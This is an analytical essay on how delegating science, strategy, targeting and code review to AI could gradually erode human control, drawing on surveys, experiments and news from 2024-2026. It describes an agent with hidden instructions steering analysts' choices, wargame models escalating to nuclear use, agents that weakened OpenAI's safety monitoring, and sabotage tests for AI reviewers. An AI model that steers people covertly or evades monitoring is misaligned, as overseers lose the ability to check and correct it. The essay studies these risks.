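AI has spread unevenly. In a 2026 Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, 20% had adopted coding agents, which by then wrote most of Anthropic's own code. Other uses are more common. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report on more than 1,800 scientists, found that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The report covers scientists who use ChatGPT, so the share among all scientists is presumably lower. Still, it suggests that AI is influencing which questions scientists choose in fields where it does little of the other work.

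The best evidence on how AI affects that choice predates the current agents. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became research project leaders more than a year earlier.

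To measure breadth, the researchers used a language model to map papers so that those on similar topics were close together. Papers that used AI covered about 5% less of this map than an equal-sized sample of papers that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, where it works best.

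A 5% difference is small, and the study can't establish that AI caused it. Ambitious scientists may both take up AI sooner and prefer popular topics. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, and a language model that can draw on the whole literature might instead help people find neglected questions. But gradual disempowerment would look like this in its early stages. Each scientist makes a sensible choice and could easily have made a different one, and nobody decides that the field should become narrower.

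### Who sets the agenda

The companies with the strongest models deliberately choose some of what gets studied. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved fewer than 10% of them, including some that people had worked on for decades. OpenAI had not released the model, so outside mathematicians could not run it on a different list. They can still work on whatever they like, but a doctoral student with a promising problem now has to consider whether a company might soon solve it.

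In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warned that company involvement could favour questions for their suitability to AI "rather than their deeper significance to understanding" (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). Secrecy makes this bias harder to correct. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American.

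The companies have responded to some of the criticism. OpenAI let outside experts advise on how to release each of its October results, which covered the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other topics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Consulting experts is more considerate than releasing 722 manuscripts at once, but the company still chooses the problems and academics still have to make sense of the answers. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI also offers up to 200,000 researchers free use of its public models.

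Public access to the models gives researchers back some of the choice over what to work on. Khanna, Putterman and Song did not need a company's permission to work on minimum spanning trees. The companies' influence over the research agenda therefore depends on how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell, and on who can afford to run the publicly available models at length.

Even if everyone had the best models, people would still have to read the results. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv described the limit as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Spending five minutes on each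 paper would take about 14 people eight hours a day, every day of the month.

arXiv's cap of two papers a month per submitter did not reduce total submissions, which rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each person can't do much if more people submit, and it restricts authors regardless of the quality of their papers. The cap also applies only to arXiv. Five days after it began, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A single submitter would need 30 years to post that many on arXiv under the cap.

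## What happens when AI does the strategic analysis?

Ministers cannot check an AI system's strategic advice the way mathematicians can check its proofs, by running them through a proof checker such as Lean. Suppose a supplier country restricts mineral exports, and a ministry follows its AI's recommendation to subsidise a mine at home instead of negotiating. The mine takes eight years to open, and by then the mineral's price has collapsed. The supplier may have anticipated the subsidy and flooded the market, or demand may have fallen for some other reason. The ministry cannot rerun those eight years to see whether negotiating would have worked better.

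A ministry would struggle to judge an AI adviser by its record. Suppose one AI system gives good advice on 70% of decisions and another on 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the ministry would need to see the results of about 350 decisions based on each system's advice. At ten large decisions a year, that would take 35 years per system. The ministry would also see results only for the options it chose. If the AI gave negotiation a 30% chance of success and the minister never negotiated, there would be no outcome to compare with that estimate.

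Rivals make this even harder. A move that worked last time may fail because the other side has learned from it, so even a good record goes out of date. And if the mineral supplier's government can buy the same AI model, it can ask the model what advice the minister would get.

### The obsolescence regime

Leaders may feel obliged to take the advice anyway. Cotra calls the end point of this process the "obsolescence regime", in which people who refuse to rely on AI lose to people who do. A company run on human judgment alone goes out of business, and a general who plans without AI loses to one who plans with it. People can still hold every office and sign every order, but they risk losing the office or the war if they refuse the advice.

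Competition pushes rivals to delegate strategy to AI, as it pushes laboratories to delegate review, and the strength of that pressure depends on how much good advice helps. A country with three times as many ships can win with a worse plan. Advice probably matters most where rivals make many quick decisions against each other, as in financial trading or an air war, and less in a slow dispute over minerals. But leaders respond to the advantage they think AI gives. A ministry that cannot measure whether AI's advice is better also cannot show that refusing it is safe, and a minister who refused it and then failed would find the decision hard to explain.

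### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategic analysis to score. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. ForecastBench combines questions about data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their likelihood. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to beat the median superforecaster forecast on the platform questions, by a small margin.

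The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells human forecasts, objects that those forecasters worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their predictions. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying the current market price, which is available to them. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the benchmark's entrants had scored worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters did not beat it either, so the problem is partly with the test. Still, a minister who consults an AI that repeats the market price gets an accurate forecast but not a second opinion.

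Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid part of the problem, since the AI systems cannot see the forecasts of the professionals they compete against. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the ten best bots, as a team, scored against ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. The right-hand column of the table converts each average score into an example.

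| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The difference in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but a minister is unlikely to employ any of those four.

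Most of these questions concern the next few months, and somebody else has already decided that they are worth asking. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) points out that a single probability rarely tells decision-makers what to do. They also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He works with an AI forecasting company and expects AI to make forecasting far more useful because it can immediately explain both in detail. That is plausible, but decision-makers would then rely less on probabilities and more on explanations, which nobody can score later the way they can score a probability.

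### Advice in a crisis

Wargames test whether AI can choose a course of action against an opponent who responds. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models bluffed and reasoned shrewdly about what their opponents believed. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model chose to give way, although some reduced the violence for a time.

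This looks alarming because real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. However, players are likely to escalate in a game built around escalation, and the models may have treated it as a game. Payne had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several older models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed from them on particular actions.

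*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) came closer to testing advice by asking seven models what a state should do in 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended significantly more escalation than others, and all of them treated countries differently, often recommending milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Companies have since replaced all seven models, and nobody can say which gave the best advice. But the results show that a government that switches AI suppliers may also get different foreign policy advice, without anyone having decided that it should.

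### Do experts still decide when an AI advises them?

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this by asking 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. Each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent for about an hour.

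The analysis involved four choices on which experts could reasonably disagree. One was whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to switch if the data clearly supported the other.

A coin flip set which option the agent favoured at each intermediate choice, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. They would presumably have gone with the opposite option just as often if the coin had landed the other way, so the coin settled about 72% of the choices (86 minus 14). A coin flip also set which final recommendation the agent favoured. That moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis,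 the agent's assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. An adviser that settles the intermediate choices may be able to shape the final recommendation without arguing for it.

When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A minister who read their reports would have taken the reports for independent human judgment.

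Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and a busy analyst may sensibly accept a suggestion on a point she has no view about. But when the agent disagreed with a position the analysts had already taken, they switched 60% of the time. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the participants were new to agriculture and that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started.

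A persuasive human colleague might influence a decision as much as an AI does. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), one of the larger studies of officials, did not find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. However, the algorithm gave a prediction and could not argue for it as a language model can. The civil servants had also just lived through a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them wary.

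Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, while those who talked to one another became more cautious. The ChatGPT users' forecasts turned out worse. The study covered only one share, so the cautious group may just have been lucky. But talking to colleagues also offered something ChatGPT did not, since each person might know or fear something different.

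This difference matters more than whether people trust machines too much. KIberblick reports that Anthropic's agent, when not assigned a preference, chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If fifty analysts all used it, most of them would favor the same options, and readers would no longer see the disagreement that shows the evidence is open to interpretation.

### What people ask for help with

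People already bring AI a good deal of work that matters. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. An AI classifier judged how reversible each task was, who would see the result and how much harm a mistake could do. It then assigned one of four levels:

- Ephemeral tasks (20%) are private and fully reversible.
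- Operational tasks (24%) have moderate stakes, for instance within a team.
- Consequential tasks (44%) affect outsiders, are hard to undo or could have a large financial or operational effect within an organisation.
- High-stakes tasks (12%) are irreversible or could have major public, financial or legal effects.

Consequential and high-stakes tasks together make up 56% of the conversations that contained a task to assess. Since 34% of conversations contained none, that is about 37% of all conversations. The "consequential" category is broad and could include an important email to a client. The researchers refined the classifier until it agreed with their own judgments on samples of only ten conversations.

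The study offers some reassurance about control. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. People used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones. However, a record of who led a conversation doesn't show whose assumptions decided the result. The analysts in Anthropic's trial would probably have counted as leading, since they gave the instructions and made the final recommendation.

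In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told *Dagens Industri* that he quite often asked ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Some governments and companies have given AI a formal role. The United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, in January 2026. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further in October 2025 and gave an AI system a vote on its board.

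These announcements reveal little about how much the advice affects decisions. An AI with a board seat is at least easy to see, and the other directors can outvote it. Kristersson's habit is fairly safe if he forms his own opinion first. A leader has less protection when officials use an AI to help write a briefing and don't tell her, because she has no reason to ask what the AI left out.

### Targeting in the Iran war

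The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an example of analysis becoming much faster than the people who approve it. The American military used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps staff find and select targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

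One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have an average of 86 seconds for each. Ten people working around the clock would have about 14 minutes per target. Both figures could be far off, because the strikes happened within those 24 hours but the reviews may have happened earlier. Military planners prepare lists of fixed targets well before a war, and ten people working around the clock for the previous 30 days could have spent about seven hours on each target. Staff may also have approved several targets together as parts of one site. However, each review would have been shorter if several people had to review every target in turn, and staff might have had only minutes to review a target that appeared during the day, such as a mobile missile launcher.

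Reviewing targets early is also dangerous, because a school may open in a building after an analyst has recorded it as military. A careful review of the old record would not reveal this, so someone would have to check the building again shortly before the strike, when there is least time.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, but they place the failure with different people:

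- If the intelligence was outdated, the person approving the strike may have had no reason to refuse, and the people best placed to prevent it were those responsible for updating the records. The same mistake could have happened without AI.
- If someone ignored a warning, at least one person knew enough to object and another had the chance to listen. People then kept the ability to decide otherwise and did not use it.
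- If staff relied too much on AI, they may have had the authority to stop the strike but not the time or the habit of questioning the system's selections.

By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but no public record settles whether it or its critics are right. It is still unclear whether Maven selected the school, what the reviewers saw, how long they had and what happened to any warnings.

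Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…* (2026). Both statements can be true without establishing who had real authority over the strike. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped if the person approving the strike saw only an incorrect record.

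### Who supplies the adviser

By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already disputing who should control the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

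The government may have had other motives for the designation. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case decided in September, but that ruling still stood in mid-November.

Whatever the motives, the argument about influence has some force, and it applies to every supplier. A company can shape a model's advice through training, which affects everything the model does, or through instructions that the user never sees. The second method may require little. In Anthropic's own trial, the agent argued for one side without lying or falsifying data, but seldom explained why a competent expert might choose the other. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned its views. A supplier could influence a general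 staff in the same way, even unintentionally, since a model has preferences even when nobody has chosen them.

Switching to a more obliging supplier would not remove this influence. A government that trained its own model would transfer the influence to the officials and contractors who trained it, and they might be harder to identify than a company with a published policy.

An AI supplier that can refuse work may also protect the public. Institutions used to depend on scientists and analysts who could object or leave, as Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. When AI does their work, the company that supplies it is one of the few outsiders that can still refuse. But the access that lets a company prevent its model from helping with mass surveillance could also let it change the model's advice to a minister on a trade dispute, and the minister would have trouble detecting the change.

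## Can people check work they no longer do?

The minister could ask her own staff to check the AI's advice on the mineral dispute, and the director of the battery laboratory could ask a chemist to go through the experiments behind a proposal. The people checking would need enough time to read the work and enough knowledge to find fault with it, and delegation can leave them without enough of either.

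### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by catching errors. A company with plenty of good reviewers can still have an oversight gap if it skips review to save time or money.

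Automation could help people check work they no longer do. A researcher who no longer writes code has more time to read it. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better AI tools may catch mistakes that people miss, and the agents may make fewer mistakes to begin with.

Automation could also widen the gap between how much checking is needed and how much people do. AI agents produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, and if AI progress speeds up, each decision may have larger consequences. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they used to gain by doing the work. Researchers may also spend the hours that automation saves on more research instead of review, which would add to the work that needs checking.

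Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for finding out which effects will be stronger, but they don't predict the answer. Only one metric tracks the gap directly. To use it, companies would count the defects in AI-generated work and compare work that received more oversight with work that received less. Of the oversight metrics the paper recommends to companies, this one would take the most effort, and it would reveal a problem only after someone had found the defects.

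### How much can people read?

Suppose a laboratory's staff used to review everything they produced and still spend the same amount of time reviewing. They can fully review 12.5% of their output if it grows 8-fold, and 2.2% if it grows 45-fold. Anthropic has reported both growth figures for code per engineer.

The staff could also spend some of the time they save on reviewing. If reviewing used to take a fifth of their working hours and they now did nothing else, they could review five times as much as before.

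| Growth in output | Share reviewed, same reviewing time | Share reviewed, five times the reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 25% | 100% |
| 8 times | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 45 times | 2.2% | 11% |

The first row may be the most realistic because it matches the increase in output that Anthropic's research staff typically reported. Counting lines of code overstates the problem because AI systems often write more lines than a person would for the same job, and many are tests or routine changes that a reviewer can skim. A thousand lines may also implement a single decision, such as moving data to a new format. A reviewer who understands that decision can concentrate on the few places where it might go wrong.

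Nor do people have to read everything to find out whether something is generally wrong. If a share *p* of the work is faulty and reviewers pick *n* pieces at random, the chance that they pick at least one faulty piece is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this calculation to plan random examinations of whether staff understand their own work. If 10% of the work would fail, 22 examinations give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 45 examinations. These numbers are the same whether the laboratory produces a thousand pieces of work a month or a million, so sampling scales far better than full review.

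Sampling works less well for rare faults. If one piece in a thousand is faulty, reviewers need to examine about 2,300 for the same 90% chance of finding one. If a single change would ruin a training run, a random review of 2.2% of all changes has only a 2.2% chance of including it. Reviewers can improve those odds by concentrating on the changes that could do the most damage, but only if somebody knows which changes those are.

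### Review in open-source projects

Companies publish little about how carefully people review AI's work, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects. They examined 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations, comparing the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They measured how many accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) had a review from a person other than the author, and how many comments those reviewers left per thousand lines.

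By the end of the study, the median amount of code submitted by 337 regular contributors had risen by 183%. The table compares early 2024 with June 2026 and leaves out a small group of accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
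| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, while comments per thousand lines fell by more than half because each change also got longer. Reviewers commented about as often on changes with traces of AI as on those without. The decline in review is therefore milder than the per-line figure suggests, although a longer change also has more places where a reviewer could miss a mistake.

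The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes is not very robust either. It disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more regular contributors.

Review rates fell most among accounts that submit in bulk, 42 of which had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to around 40%. Meanwhile, these accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. If research moves towards a few people each running many agents, these accounts' review rates may predict future rates better than the averages do.

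Counting comments is a crude way to measure attention. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, and automatic tools may already have fixed the small mistakes that used to attract comments. The line counts include files that software generated and nobody needed to read. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some of the changes in the middle column probably involved AI too. The study did not measure whether more defects got through review, though it cites earlier research that linked participation in reviews to software quality after release.

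Evidence from inside the companies is mostly testimony. In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said that his colleagues were coming to depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, wrote on X that staff now had to ask one copy of the company's model to read what another had produced, whereas "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". Bodkin and colleagues quote both. Two researchers can't speak for a whole company, and Selsam was writing to warn people about AI, but both were describing a change they had seen at work.

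In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, placed the company on the third step of his own scale of AI adoption, where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people handle only the exceptions. He said the company was "pushing toward" the fourth step, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may gradually get worse at checking work they no longer do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation in industrial plants leaves operators to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. Operators then face the hardest cases with less practice than before, because machines do the routine work.

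Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library.

In a study by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone reviewing AI's work needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them.

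Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all the code, finished fastest and scored 39% on average. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their work, took the longest and scored 24%. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it about the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the people who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. Still, people can learn while using AI.

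Getting people to practise without AI may be hard, however. In two of the researchers' early pilots, between a quarter and about a third of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

The experiment lasted about an hour, used an old model and gave people no strong reason to learn the library. The researchers suspect that an agent that does the whole task might leave people with even less to learn from. But the experiment tested how people acquire a new skill, and an experienced chemist who delegates her work already has the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that most randomised experiments are small and study people who are still learning, whereas workplace data mostly covers skilled people.

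Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The study included only colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

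A fall of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. This was also the only study in which the review found direct evidence that doctors had lost skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* likewise describes evidence on the long-term effects as scarce. Three months would be a very short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. They may instead have become less vigilant, which would be easier to reverse.

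Some evidence suggests that AI helps people learn. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described using AI for work previously beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills from it. But Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and people can easily mistake finishing a task for learning how to do it. Self-reports can be accurate, though, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where the AI group correctly reported having learned less.

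AI may broaden what people can do while weakening their understanding of each part of the work. That could be a good tradeoff for a developer who wants to build a website, but it is worse for a laboratory that relies on the same developer to notice when an agent has broken an experiment in a way that isn't obvious.

### How much understanding is enough?

People don't need every skill they used to have in order to supervise AI. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least understanding that someone in a particular role needs for her oversight to be meaningful. She must be able to do three things:

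- find errors and unsupported steps in the AI's output, even when it reads well
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, without an AI summary
- recognise when the evidence is too weak or the risk too high to go ahead

Being good at one of these does not make up for lacking another. A programmer can forget a command's exact syntax and still be above the threshold, but she has to know what the program must always do and how it might fail. A doctor may rely on AI for diagnosis but must still be able to identify other illnesses that would fit the symptoms.

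Lin and colleagues suggest testing people without AI's help, for instance by planting a bug in a program or an error in a patient's record. The battery laboratory could do the same by altering one measurement in a report and seeing whether its chemists noticed. If they didn't, the director could still reject the AI's next proposal, but nobody on her staff could give her a good reason to do so.

However, Lin and colleagues ran no such tests and did not measure the threshold for any job. Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit, but have not yet tried it.

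It is also unclear whether oversight fails at a threshold. Lin and colleagues argue that it tends to collapse abruptly once understanding falls too low, while routine work continues to look fine. But a gradual loss could also look abrupt if nobody tested people's understanding until an emergency. If there is a sharp threshold, a laboratory can safely delegate until it gets close, but if people miss slightly more errors with each handover, the laboratory has to decide how many it will accept, and it will be tempted to accept a few more each time.

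### Can AI review AI?

One response is to have AI do the reviewing, since it reads fast enough to keep up and doesn't get bored. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had got past the checks the company used at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement.

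The estimate is weaker evidence that AI could replace human reviewers, because it covers only bugs that caused incidents. It doesn't show how many of the bugs that people caught in time the AI would have missed. The AI would also have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind the incidents.

A company could run the reviewer several times, but this helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose every copy misses the same 10% of bugs, and each independently misses 30% of the rest. A single copy then misses 37% of all bugs, two copies together miss 18%, and five miss just over 10%. Adding another hundred copies would hardly help, because they would miss the same 10%. A person who missed half of all bugs would be a worse reviewer than any one copy, but if her mistakes were unrelated to theirs, adding her to the five would cut the share of bugs missed to about 5%.

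Shared blind spots are most likely when the same model writes the work and reviews it. If an agent misreads a request, a second copy may misread it the same way and approve the result. A model from another company might misread it differently, although models from different companies can also make similar judgments.

AI review also depends on the agents not interfering with the reviewing system. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

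Companies can test how well AI review works. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a closed copy of the company's systems, then counting how often the usual checks catch it. But the test covers only the kinds of sabotage the AI attempts, and a model that sabotages work on instruction may behave differently from one that does so unprompted.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that such review is adequate. They see more promise in using AI to help human reviewers, for example by writing critiques. Researchers are also developing scalable oversight, which refers to ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company relying on these methods in production. Some developers, including the startup Recursive,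 want to automate AI research without human inspection, though Recursive acknowledges that doing this safely is an unsolved problem.

Demanding proof that AI review is adequate is a little one-sided, since nobody has shown that human review is adequate either. A better reason to keep people involved is that they make different mistakes from the AI. They can also object to work without mistakes, for instance because they think the laboratory should be studying something else.

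Machine checking works best for formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules instead of learning from data, so it does not share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof.

Programmers can use formal proof to show that software meets a specification, but they still have to get the specification right. Suppose a specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone who has written a few sorting programs would probably notice the missing requirement.

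## Would well-aligned AI make the handover safe?

The director of the battery laboratory would need far fewer checks if she could count on her AI systems to make the choices she would make if she knew what they know. Real authority would still have passed to them, but they would use it as she wished.

### The case for yes

An aligned adviser would do more than follow orders. Before the director approved the next handover, it would tell her that only two of her chemists could still run the electrolyte experiments by themselves and that both were about to retire. It would also list the programmes it had dropped and explain why she might have kept one of them.

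Good advisers would also help those who could never afford them, such as a tenant facing her landlord's lawyers or a small country negotiating with a large one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with automated competitors. Two laboratories that would both prefer to keep human review could ask their systems to draft an agreement and work out how to monitor it.

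In online discussions of the paper, some critics use this point to argue that selfishness is enough to prevent the whole scenario. Shareholders, board members and ministers like having power, so before reorganising anything important they will ask an AI how the change would affect their own position. If the honest answer is that they would become figureheads, they will refuse. Some organisations will still get this wrong, but outsiders with honest advisers of their own will notice and can use courts and elections to contain the damage. People can even let AI make every business decision, as long as they still decide how to spend the profits. On this view, people would lose control only if the AI was misaligned or if a few people used it to take power from everyone else.

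The objection is strong because powerful people tend to be good at holding on to power, and it is unclear why they would fail to ask such an obvious question. Defenders of the gradual story sometimes cite the British monarchy, since the tax authority still collects money in the King's name but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. However, British monarchs did not lose their power through inattention. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, and later monarchs who gave up power peacefully knew what had happened to those two.

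Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the objection in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that people could lose control even if no AI system disobeyed, misunderstood its instructions or colluded with other systems. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen misread the paper by assuming that people will own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expects competition to push many owners into letting their systems act autonomously.

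### Obedient systems in competition

Suppose two companies compete for the same market. The managers of company A tell their AI to make the company as strong as possible by the end of the year. The managers of company B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. B's condition slows it down, because some decisions have to wait for a person. If the stronger company takes the whole market, A wins, but its managers may no longer be running it, even though both AI systems did exactly what their clients asked.

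A's managers could have given better instructions by telling their AI to run the company at any speed and then return control to them. If the AI reliably did so, they would give up decisions for a while but keep ownership, and B's managers would have lost only because they insisted on making decisions themselves.

Testing whether an AI will hand back control takes time. An honest AI adviser might tell a manager that it could build a successor that would win the market, with a 90% chance that the successor would be aligned. A manager facing bankruptcy might well accept. Her decision would be informed by excellent advice, but everyone else would share the 10% risk of a misaligned successor.

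Advisers could help the two companies agree not to take such risks. The companies would then have to divide the gains from cooperating, and there is seldom one obviously fair way to do so. Each adviser's job would be to push for a larger share for its own company.

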